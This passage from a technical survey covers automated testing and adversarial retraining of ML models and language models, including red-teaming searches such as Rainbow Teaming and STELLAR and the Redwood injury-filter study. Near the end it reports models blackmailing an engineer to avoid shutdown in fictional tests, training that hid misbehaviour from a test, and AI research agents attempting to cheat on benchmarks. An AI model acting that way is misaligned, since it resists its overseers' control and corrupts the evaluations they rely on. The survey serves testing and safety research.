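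The critics also question how Yuan and colleagues showed that their measure was better. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues assumed that images with slight adversarial changes that don't alter the network's answer are a weaker test set than ordinary images, and they counted it in a measure's favour if it scored the altered images lower. Kim and colleagues created 101 networks with planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. The assumption that the altered images are clearly worse therefore looks unsafe, though a difference of two doesn't prove that they are better.

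They suggest replacing the average with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is closely related to geometric diversity. The determinant captures the shape of the outputs better but can still fall when a tester adds tests. All of these internal measures also require white-box access, which developers building on another company's language model usually lack.

### Grids of features

The alternative is to divide the behaviour space by properties that anyone can observe. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, is the best-known method for filling such a division. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. Applied to testing, it works like this:

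1. Divide the space into a grid, for example ten topics by ten writing styles, which makes 100 cells.
2. Pick a stored test at random and alter it.
3. Run the new test, score how badly the model fails, and work out which cell the test belongs to.
4. Store the test if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the test already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

The archive therefore keeps a test that scores 0.3 if its cell is empty, but discards one that scores 0.8 if its cell already holds a test that scores 0.9. This prevents the archive from filling up with versions of one successful attack, such as the "invisible" questions that Perez and colleagues obtained from reinforcement learning. Mild failures are also useful starting points, because altering one may produce a serious failure in the same cell or a neighbouring one.

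Rainbow Teaming applied this approach to language models in 2024, using a language model to rewrite the stored prompts. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe Rainbow Teaming's archive as a grid of fixed styles and topics. They also mention a successor, Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of earlier prompts to avoid repeating them. They argue that these methods often struggle to find the most harmful attacks because the model that rewrites the prompts never learns from its results. Training that model addresses this, but its attacks then tend to become less varied.

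The share of filled cells is easy to explain to a manager or a regulator, but an empty cell is ambiguous, because the model may be robust there or the search may have run few tests there. Reporting the number of tests in each cell reduces this ambiguity, but by the calculation behind the 3/n bound, even ten passed tests in a cell are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

### A search that rewards distance from earlier failures

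A set of 900 tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a grid of 11.7 million cells, so Sorokin and colleagues reward each test for its distance from the failures already found. Their original tool, STELLAR, searched only for failures. STELLAR-D adds this reward and replaces some of the weaker tests with random new ones. STELLAR-DS chooses those replacements more carefully.

For the navigation assistant, STELLAR-DS begins with 20 random combinations of features and turns each one into numbers. Values with a natural order become fractions. For example, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25 when the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. Values without an order, such as hospital, bar and restaurant, become 0, 1 and 2. The search can raise or lower a rating slightly, but it can only swap one venue type for another, because a midpoint between a hospital and a restaurant has no meaning. Rules remove impossible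 combinations, such as a car repair shop with a preferred cuisine.

A language model then writes the request. For a polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4, it produced "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The assistant answers, and the tool calculates three scores:

- Response quality is 0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up, as judged by a language model.
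- Content measures how well the suggested venue matches the request.
- Distance is the gap between the request and the most similar failure in the archive. The tool measures it between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

A test counts as a failure if either of the first two scores is below 0.75. If a middling mark is worth half, a relevant but slightly wordy answer with no suggested next step scores 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70 and fails, even if the bar it recommends is perfect. Some failures in this study therefore reflect BMW's style preferences rather than errors that would send a driver to the wrong place.

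The search ranks tests much as MoEvA2 does, favouring low quality scores and large distances, so it can keep an unusual test that isn't the worst failure. It adds a failure to the archive only if the distance to the nearest archived failure is above 0.2. A request at distances of 0.15 and 0.60 from two archived failures isn't added, because the smaller distance is below 0.2.

In every round, the tool combines and alters the better tests and replaces some of the worst. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random. STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each place and takes the one farthest from the archive. If three candidates have distances of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.42, it inserts the one at 0.55. This greedy choice pushes the search towards regions it has explored little, whether or not they seem likely to contain failures.

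Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests over 48 days of computing. They tested language models on their own with unsafe requests, and also tested two navigation assistants and two car-control assistants. BMW supplied one of each pair. To compare variety, they pooled the failures from all the methods and clustered them by the meaning of the request and the answer. They then drew equal numbers of failures from each method, because a method with more failures would otherwise reach more clusters. Coverage is the share of clusters that appear in a method's sample.

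They also calculated the normalised entropy, which shows how evenly the failures are spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where pᵢ is the share of failures in cluster i and k is the number of clusters. With four clusters and 25 failures in each, the entropy is 1. With 97 failures in one cluster and one in each of the others, it is 0.12, although coverage is 100% in both cases.

The table shows results for four of the systems. The failure counts are averages per two-hour run, taken across the language models behind each system.

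| System | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: STELLAR-DS | Failures: random | Coverage: STELLAR | Coverage: STELLAR-DS | Coverage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

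On the fifth system, BMW's prototype for car controls, STELLAR-DS and random testing found almost the same number of failures (147 and 144), and every method reached 95% or 96% coverage. Averaged over all five systems, coverage was 72% for STELLAR, 77% for STELLAR-D, and 78% for both STELLAR-DS and random testing.

Guided search found more failures than random testing on most systems, and rewarding distance made those failures more varied but fewer. In the paper's table, the diversified search, STELLAR-DS, found between 25% and 45% fewer failures than the original, STELLAR, and against one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, it found 39 instead of 155. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the two searches' failure rates as comparable.

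The comparison with random testing uses equal samples, so the tie shows only that a fixed number of failures from each method is about equally varied. It doesn't measure how many types of failure each method finds in two hours. On the unsafe requests, STELLAR-DS had 120 failures to draw on and random testing had 77, so STELLAR-DS may well have reached more clusters in total. In the cost formula, equal samples compare u, the share of failures that are new, but leave out the difference in p.

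The 78% coverage is also measured against clusters that contain only failures found by at least one of the compared methods, so a kind of failure that they all missed doesn't lower any method's coverage. Some clusters may consist of cases that the judge wrongly marked as failures, because a search that rewards unfamiliar failures will also collect unfamiliar false alarms. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 for car controls but only 0.79 for unsafe requests and 0.71 for navigation.

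### Estimating what remains unseen

A tester can estimate how much the pooled failures leave out by looking at how many types have appeared only once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n sampled failures include f₁ types that occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If testing has found 1,000 failures, 40 of which are the only example of their type, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 4%. A failure picked at random from the 1,000 differs in type from the other 999 only if it is one of those 40. The next failure should be about as likely to differ in type from those already found.

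The result is a share of future failures, not of failure types. The types already found account for about 96% of future failures, but the other 4% could belong to a single type or to hundreds of very rare ones. A low estimate therefore does not rule out rare types that are dangerous.

The estimate also depends on how the tester defines the types. Splitting "ignores part of the request" into separate types for windows, lights and heating would raise the estimate by creating more types with only one example. A judge's false alarms can also raise it, since each odd mistake may look like a new type.

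The method's most important assumption is that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A guided search breaks this assumption because it builds new tests from old ones. Suppose a search derives 990 of its 1,000 failures from three early finds and produces ten other types once each. The formula gives 1%, but this figure is low because the search kept building on the same three finds. The figure could instead be too high for STELLAR-DS, which removes near-copies and rewards distance, and so produces more types with a single example than independent sampling would.

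The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random tests and apply the formula only to their failures. The estimate applies to real use if the random tests imitate it, but tests that choose every combination of features equally often give an estimate only for that artificial mixture.

Random testing of BMW's navigation assistant produced about 125 failures in two hours, enough for a rough estimate. The unsafe requests produced only 21 failures against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If five of those were the only examples of their type, the estimate would be 24%, with a wide margin of error. If a system never fails in random testing, the formula can't produce an estimate, and the tester has only the 3/n bound.

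### Measures of diversity that disagree

Two reasonable measures of variety can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared three searches for prompts that draw toxic replies from a small Llama model. RainbowPlus, a relative of Rainbow Teaming, fills a fixed grid of risk categories and attack styles. ToxSearch looks only for the most toxic replies, and ToxSearch-S divides its prompts into "species" that it discovers during the search.

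A new prompt joins the nearest species if its distance from that species' best prompt is below 0.25. The distance is 0.7 times the difference in meaning between the two prompts plus 0.3 times the difference between their replies, which a classifier scores for eight kinds of toxicity. If the prompts differ by 0.2 in meaning and their replies differ by 0.5, the distance is 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29, so the new prompt does not join that species. Prompts that fit no species go into a reserve, where they may later form a new one. Shelar and Desell argue that a fixed grid can miss attacks that fit none of its cells, whereas this method can discover categories that nobody listed.

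The researchers ran RainbowPlus and ToxSearch-S seven times each, with 1,000 evaluations per run. They then measured the variety of the 50 most toxic distinct prompts from each run in two ways. RainbowPlus's prompts were farther apart on average, but ToxSearch-S's formed more clusters.

The conflict follows partly from the clustering method, DBSCAN. With the settings in this study, it forms a cluster only where at least three prompts lie close together, and it treats isolated prompts as noise. Fifty prompts that are all far apart would have a large average distance and no clusters, while ten tight groups of five would make ten clusters. Sorokin and colleagues also tried DBSCAN, but rejected it because it labelled so many failures as noise, and chose a method that puts every failure in a cluster.

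Coverage and entropy can also conflict. On BMW's car-control prototype with the Kimi K2 Thinking model, testing every combination of four features reached 100% of the failure clusters, more than any other method. But its entropy was the lowest of the five methods, at 88%, because its failures were concentrated in fewer of them.

Clusters that are too broad can be as easy to cover as neurons. Kim and colleagues applied one clustering method to 10,000 small photographs and obtained 40 clusters, so 40 well-chosen photographs covered them all. They present this as evidence that a small set can represent the variety of a large one. The result could equally mean that the clusters are too broad, since few developers would accept 40 photographs as a full test of an image classifier.

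For a developer repairing a system, the most useful unit to count is probably a problem that an engineer would fix separately. Sorokin and colleagues came close to using this unit when they showed the failure clusters from the car-control prototype to a BMW specialist with seven years' experience. The specialist read 20 tests from each cluster, considered all the failures realistic, and recommended merging related clusters, which left six types. The most common type was ignoring part of a request, and the rarest was refusing a harmless instruction, apparently because the user had asked the assistant to "kill the fan".

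Even these types overlap. The researchers use the same reply to illustrate two of them, changing something the user didn't mention and confirming a change the assistant didn't make. Automatic clustering puts each failure in only one group, so it can't record that a reply has both problems.

### Features left out of the grid

Every external measure starts from a choice of features, and a test set can reach full coverage without varying a feature that the tester left out. Suppose a tester fills all 100 cells of a grid of topics and styles using only English requests. If the model fails on one topic whenever the request is in Welsh, more English tests will not reveal the failure, and coverage will stay at 100%.

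Letting the missing feature vary at random helps a little. If requests come in five languages with equal probability and the failure occurs only with one particular topic, style and language, a single test in the cell for that topic and style has a 20% chance of finding it. Ten tests there raise the chance to 89%. But a generator may vary the language very little, and coverage doesn't show which languages the tests have used.

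The BMW navigation assistant had the highest coverage in the study, at 99% for STELLAR-DS, but Sorokin and colleagues had to leave price out of its features because of a technical problem with the venue search. The figure therefore doesn't cover requests for a cheap restaurant. All the requests were also single text messages, whereas drivers talk to the real system, often over engine noise, and may correct themselves or ask a second question. The tests imitated speech with filler words and words that sound alike, but the researchers leave longer conversations to future work.

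A tester can look for features missing from the list by comparing results within each cell. If the model passes some tests and fails others that have the same listed features, then either its answers vary from run to run or something outside the list affects them. Repeating each test a few times helps show which explanation applies. If the same requests fail every time, comparing them with the ones that pass may reveal the missing feature. Failures reported by users can also help reveal missing features, particularly failures in cells where every generated test has passed.

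## Retraining a model on generated tests

The obvious way to repair a model is to train it on its confirmed failures, paired with the correct answers. It will normally pass those tests afterward, so the developer also needs to know whether it now handles similar, untested inputs and whether the training has made it worse at ordinary work.

### Three ways to train on failures

Adversarial training generates new failing inputs for as long as the model is learning. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the aim is to find the parameters θ that achieve

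min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training examples, δ is a change to the input x, and S is the set of changes allowed. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack such as PGD, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on whatever the attack found.

Suppose the rules allow three changes to a loan application, and the model's losses on the results are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3. The attack chooses the third change because it produces the highest loss, and the model trains on the result. If the loss on the third then falls to 0.4 but the loss on the second rises to 0.9, the next attack will choose the second. The training examples therefore change as the model's weaknesses change, but they cover only the weaknesses that the attack can find.

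Each PGD step computes one gradient, as a training step does, so training with a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much computation as normal training. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite 8 to 10 times as typical.

Adversarial retraining is simpler. The developer attacks the finished model once, adds the results to the original training data and trains the model again on the enlarged set. This also works for forests of decision trees. But all the new examples target the old model, so the retrained one may fail on other inputs.

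Adversarial fine-tuning starts with normal training and switches to adversarial examples for the last few epochs, or passes through the data. If an adversarial epoch takes eight times as much compute as a normal one, eight normal epochs followed by two adversarial ones take as much compute as 24 normal epochs, compared with 80 for ten adversarial epochs.

These ratios assume a fast attack. The table shows how long generating the examples would take for a malware detector trained on 100,000 files for ten epochs, if attacks run one at a time. It assumes 0.002 seconds per example for PGD and 45.3 seconds for AIMED, which edits real program files.

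| Procedure | Examples generated | With PGD | With AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, all ten epochs | 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 524 days |
| Fine-tuning, last two epochs | 200,000 | 7 minutes | 105 days |
| Retraining once on 1,500 extra files | 1,500 | 3 seconds | 19 hours |

### Cheap examples in place of realistic ones

Because realistic attacks are so slow, a developer would much rather train on PGD's output, even though no real program matches it. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested in 2022 whether that works. In three domains where realistic attacks were between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower than unrealistic ones, they trained models on equal numbers of examples of each kind and measured robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples from a stated attack that a model gets right.

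For text, the low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which changes characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms and might produce "faintly executed comedy". That is odd English, but a proofreading program flagged only 7.3% of TextFooler's successful examples, compared with 87.4% of DeepWordBug's. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, for one normal epoch and four adversarial ones. They then attacked both versions with PWWS, another synonym attack, which neither had trained on.

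| Accuracy against PWWS | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Offensive tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 12.2% | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuned on DeepWordBug | 19.6% | 28.0% | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuned on TextFooler | 27.5% | 45.0% | 45.7% |

The quickly generated examples gave between a third and just over half of the improvement that the realistic ones did. Continuing training for up to 20 epochs, with about four times as many quickly generated examples, did not close the gap. Four DeepWordBug examples take 0.60 seconds to generate and one TextFooler example takes 0.70, so the realistic examples helped more for a similar generating time. However, training on TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 83.7% to 80.5%, a loss that Dyrmishi and colleagues call negligible but that many businesses would notice.

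In botnet detection, training on unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, worked as well as training on realistic ones. The researchers trained detectors for three botnets on examples from PGD, none of which satisfied the domain constraints, and then attacked the detectors with FENCE, whose examples do satisfy them. The detectors' accuracy on FENCE's examples rose from 0%, 85% and 71% before this training to 100% for all three, the same as detectors trained on FENCE's examples.

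PGD was also eight times faster than FENCE and did less damage to ordinary performance. On the Virut botnet, the chance that the detector ranked a random botnet record above a random normal one fell from 80% to 79% after training with PGD, but to 72% after training with FENCE.

The malware results were the opposite. The researchers retrained a random forest on altered versions of 1,500 malicious files.

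| Examples added | Obey the listed rules | Accuracy on ordinary files | Accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's own examples helped. Raising the number of examples that take less compute to generate from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. MoEvA2's feature vectors (fourth row) satisfied every rule on the list but didn't help either, so satisfying the rules is not enough to make an example useful for retraining.

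The 95.24% may make the retrained forest look better than it is, because the same attack supplied both the training examples and the test. AIMED always changed the same 266 features, so the forest could have learned to recognise AIMED's edits specifically. A test with another program-altering attack, like the one with PWWS for text, would have shown whether it had.

### Direction and size of the changes

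Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by comparing where the attacks move an input. For direction, they use cosine similarity. If a cheap attack changes an input by the vector a and a realistic attack changes it by b, then

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

With two features, the changes (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, so they point almost the same way. The changes (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of zero. For size, the researchers define

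aggressiveness = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x* − x‖

where x′ is the altered input and x* is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input half as far as that example.

| Domain | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Did cheap examples help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
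| Text (two datasets) | 0.89 and 0.92 | 0.90 and 0.78 | 0.84 and 0.80 | Partly |
| Botnets (three) | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 | Fully |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | No |

They argue that training on examples that take little compute to generate protects a model if those examples move inputs in the same direction as the realistic attack and about as far. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, PGD changed nearly every feature and MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed the features that record which outside functions a program imports.

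The direction of the changes fits the results better than their size does. On two of the three botnets, FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD, yet training with PGD still worked. AIMED's average of 42.26 may also depend on a few extreme files, since the paper prints a standard deviation of 629 that seems to go with it. Neither direction nor size explains why DeepWordBug's examples helped only partly with text, since they matched TextFooler's well on both. The researchers point out that TextFooler's examples were more spread out, by 6% to 104% depending on the class of text, and so reached areas that DeepWordBug's did not.

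Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if examples that take little compute to generate bring no improvement on a small scale, adding more won't help. Three domains are too few to support such a general rule, but starting with a small test is sound advice. AIMED can generate 300 examples in less than four hours, and that is enough for a developer to make a first comparison with PGD's examples before committing to either method.

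### Results for tabular models

Simonetto and colleagues retrained their 2021 models on valid records found by the genetic search MoEvA2. They then ran the same search again, letting it move records four times as far as it had moved the training examples.

| Model | MoEvA2's success before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Botnet traffic, neural network | 100% | 0.8% |
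| Loans, forest | 41.5% | 3.9% |
| Botnet traffic, forest | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Malware, forest | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Phishing addresses, forest | 31.9% | 22.1% |

The same procedure almost eliminated one network's failures but barely reduced those of the malware forest, so a developer can't assume a method that worked on one dataset will work on another.

The strength of the attack that supplies the examples matters too. Retraining the loan network on records from C-PGD, a weaker gradient attack, lowered MoEvA2's success rate only to 94.9%, compared with 85.2% after retraining on the same number of MoEvA2 records generated from the same original applications. Retraining on MoEvA2's records also lowered C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to 2.70%, while retraining on C-PGD's own records lowered it only to 8.78%.

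Even a modest repair can make failures harder to find. MoEvA2 succeeded on 84% of applications after 12 rounds of search against the original loan network, but needed 100 rounds to do as well against the retrained one. A 12-round test of the retrained network would therefore have exaggerated the improvement.

Two years later, the same group tested neural networks. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) ran full adversarial training with examples that ignored the domain constraints and so took less computation to generate. They then attacked the networks with a combination of gradient attacks and MoEvA2 that satisfied the constraints.

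| Data and network | Accuracy under attack, normal training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 8.8% | 56.7% |
| Phishing addresses, VIME | 49.2% | 69.7% |
| Loans, RLN | 0.1% | 66.1% |
| Loans, VIME | 6.6% | 14.7% |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 40.8% | 94.0% |

The last row strengthens the botnet result of Dyrmishi and colleagues. FENCE follows gradients, so a detector could have withstood it just because its gradients had become uninformative. MoEvA2, which uses no gradients, also did badly against the detector trained on unconstrained examples.

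The paper concludes that the examples that take the least computation to generate are sufficient for tabular models. They clearly helped, but the experiment included no networks trained on valid records, so it can't show whether those would have done better. The VIME loan network also still got 85% of the attacked applications wrong, which is hard to call sufficient protection. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models and seven hardening methods in finance, healthcare and security. The trained models are public, so a developer with a similar problem can test several methods before training a new model.

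### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research describe a system built to continue a story without injuring any of the characters. A language model proposes the next sentence, and a classifier rejects it if its injury score is too high. The failure that matters is an injury that the classifier lets through. The researchers relied mainly on people to find these failures because, although attack software can check a loan record against rules, it takes a reader to tell whether a sentence implies that someone got hurt.

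The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story extracts, of which 10% contained an injury. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds, labelled the results and trained a new classifier after each round on everything collected so far:

1. Contractors wrote extracts by hand and submitted those that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
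2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful extracts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote extracts with the help of a purpose-built tool, which gave 4,904 examples.

Labellers found injuries in only 46%, 21% and 62% of the extracts in the three sets. The remaining extracts were not failures, but they could still be used for training once they were correctly labelled. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary extract for each adversarial one they added.

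The tool used the classifier's gradients. It highlighted the words that most affected the score, and when a contractor clicked on one, it listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower the score. The contractor could then disguise an injury step by step while making sure the text still contained it. The table shows the average time a contractor took to find one failure.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
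|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time contractors needed to find a failure by 35% to 41%, and the adversarial training roughly doubled it. At a wage of $30 an hour, a failure found with the tool would cost $6.50 before the training and $13 afterwards. The remaining failures also seemed milder, but the evidence for this is weak because a single researcher rated ten extracts per classifier. In one of the worst failures that contractors found in the final classifier, a woman who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead as well.

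Retraining made almost no difference to how many injuries the classifier missed in ordinary story sentences. Of 100,033 sentences, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of them, and the classifiers from the three rounds missed three, two and two.

Two misses among 2,447 injuries do not prove high reliability, because the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.26% at 95% confidence. If the system generated 100 million sentences, up to 6,300 injuries could get through. The test also couldn't have detected an improvement, since the original classifier already did as well as the final one.

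The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold, at which all four classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can try another sentence when one is rejected, but a medical chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be of little use.

The doubled search times are better evidence of progress, but they apply to one group of attackers using methods the classifier had been trained against. When the researchers used the tool, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The contractors also still found a failure every 26 minutes, which is frequent for a system that is supposed never to fail.

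Extracts that fooled Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier worked nearly as well against their earlier ones. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore been there from the start, which rules out the common worry that the repairs merely replaced old weaknesses with new ones.

### Questions that people write to fool a model

Training on failures can also skew what a model learns about ordinary inputs. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues measured this in a randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They showed 741 crowd workers short Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions on each. Some workers earned a bonus for every question that fooled BERT, an early language model. Others tried to fool a second model, ELECTRA, and the rest wrote questions without seeing any model's answers. The project took seven months and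 cost about $50,000.

Training on the adversarial questions helped with other adversarial questions. On an earlier set of questions designed to fool RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% after training on the questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on the same number of ordinary questions.

The ranking mostly reversed on 12 collections of questions from other sources. On nine of them, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six the difference was more than ten percentage points. For example, it answered 35.1% of biomedical questions exactly right after ordinary training, but only 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it.

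The likely reason is that workers learned what the model was good at and avoided it. Among the ordinary validation questions, 148 of 1,130 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. Training a model only on questions like the latter therefore gives it few examples involving dates.

Kaushik and colleagues also found that training on only the questions that fooled BERT worked less well than training on a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to fool it. The model trained on the random sample scored 30.3% on biomedical questions. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the difference. If a worker marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the question counts as having fooled the model, so keeping only those questions increases the share with wrong keys. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions.

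Mixing the new questions with the 23,100 original training questions reduced the damage. BERT then scored 34.9% on biomedical questions when the new questions were the random sample of attempts, and 38.8% when they were ordinary questions.

Those adversarial questions all came from a single round against a fixed model. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds and retrained the model after each. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. One group wrote against the retrained model, a second against a model that never changed, and a third without a model. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and at least three other people checked each statement. For the final test, eight specialists wrote about 1,000 statements without a model.

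In the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the best model. Their benefit then levelled off, while the statements written against the constantly updated model kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on those statements had an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements.

An adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a developer with a small budget would do better to collect ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial data is worth its price for a developer with a large budget, because past a certain point more ordinary statements add very little. The statements written against the updated model were longer and more varied, and they grew more complex as the model improved.

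The advantage shrank when the researchers trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the same data. ALBERT scored 85.8% with the statements from the updated model and 83.1% with the ordinary ones. The twenty rounds improved the models' performance on those ten paragraphs, but the choice of data made no clear difference on two standard test sets about other texts.

### When training on the test hides the problem

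The same limit has appeared in much more capable systems. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior out.

The researchers first tried the most direct approach. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

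Training on better answers to the same scenarios was much more effective. The researchers generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics and openness, then removed those instructions before training. The model now explained its reasons as well as behaving correctly, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

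Training on scenarios like those in the original test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on that test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because the test no longer reveals the problem, even though most of it remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

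A dataset less similar to the test worked better. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has no tools to misuse and no stake in the outcome. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score on an older version of the audit.

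The content of the advice was essential. Claude had revised every answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and when the researchers skipped that step, the rate on the test was 19%. The two datasets therefore differ in answer quality as well as in distance from the test, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

A more recent study suggests that varied tests can also prevent a narrow repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements, so a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks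 but none of it on a third scored zero.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates whole conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic notes that the study did not check whether the gains would last through extensive later training on other tasks.

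### Why some tests must stay out of training

A developer who trains a model on every generated test has none left to check whether the model improved only on tests like those it was trained on. The developer therefore has to keep some tests out of the training data, and how they are chosen matters as much as how many there are.

Random selection is usually a poor way to choose which failures to hold out from retraining. Suppose 1,000 failures come from 20 templates with 50 cases each, and the developer holds out 200 cases at random. Each template will still contribute about 40 cases to the training set, so a model that has learned only the 20 templates will pass. Holding out all the cases from four templates is a better test of whether the model has learned more than the templates it trained on. Holding out a different attack or generator is better still, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did when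 they trained on TextFooler and tested with PWWS.

The developer also needs a set of ordinary inputs to check for side effects. Training on TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on film reviews by about three points, which adversarial tests alone would not have shown. The set should include harmless inputs that resemble the failures, because a model can pass every test about dangerous requests by refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

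A held-out test set becomes less reliable as a developer reuses it to choose between repairs, even if the model never trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 150 repairs, none of which works, and the model fails on 20% of inputs throughout. On a set of 100 tests, chance typically moves the measured failure rate by about four points in either direction. If the 150 results vary independently, the best one will show a failure rate of about 10%, and the developer will believe that the repair has halved the failure rate.

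Chen and colleagues, whose agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for a typical failure, acknowledge that this inflates their best scores. To address it, they had the agents improve the methods on the visible benchmarks, used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and kept Petri for a final measurement that played no part in selection.

They also used the operating system's access controls to keep the hidden data away from the agents. The precaution was reasonable, since a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work. A developer who lets an AI system make the repairs should store the final tests where that system can't read them.

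## Training attacker and defender in repeated rounds

Hidden tests show whether a repair worked, but the developer still needs new failures to train on next time, and a generator built to beat the old model may find few in the repaired one. The developer can therefore train the generator as well, and keep alternating between the two. The generator is then the attacker, and the model under test is the defender. Each round has four steps:

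1. Rollout: the attacker writes test cases, and the defender responds to them.
2. Scoring: an oracle, often a judge model, scores each response.
3. Attacker update: reinforcement learning makes the more successful test cases more likely, while the defender stays fixed.
4. Defender update: the defender trains on its responses to new attacks and to ordinary requests, while the attacker stays fixed.

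Without harmless requests in training, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *MAGIC* (2026), an early version of this training loop for language models, used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

### AdvGRPO step by step

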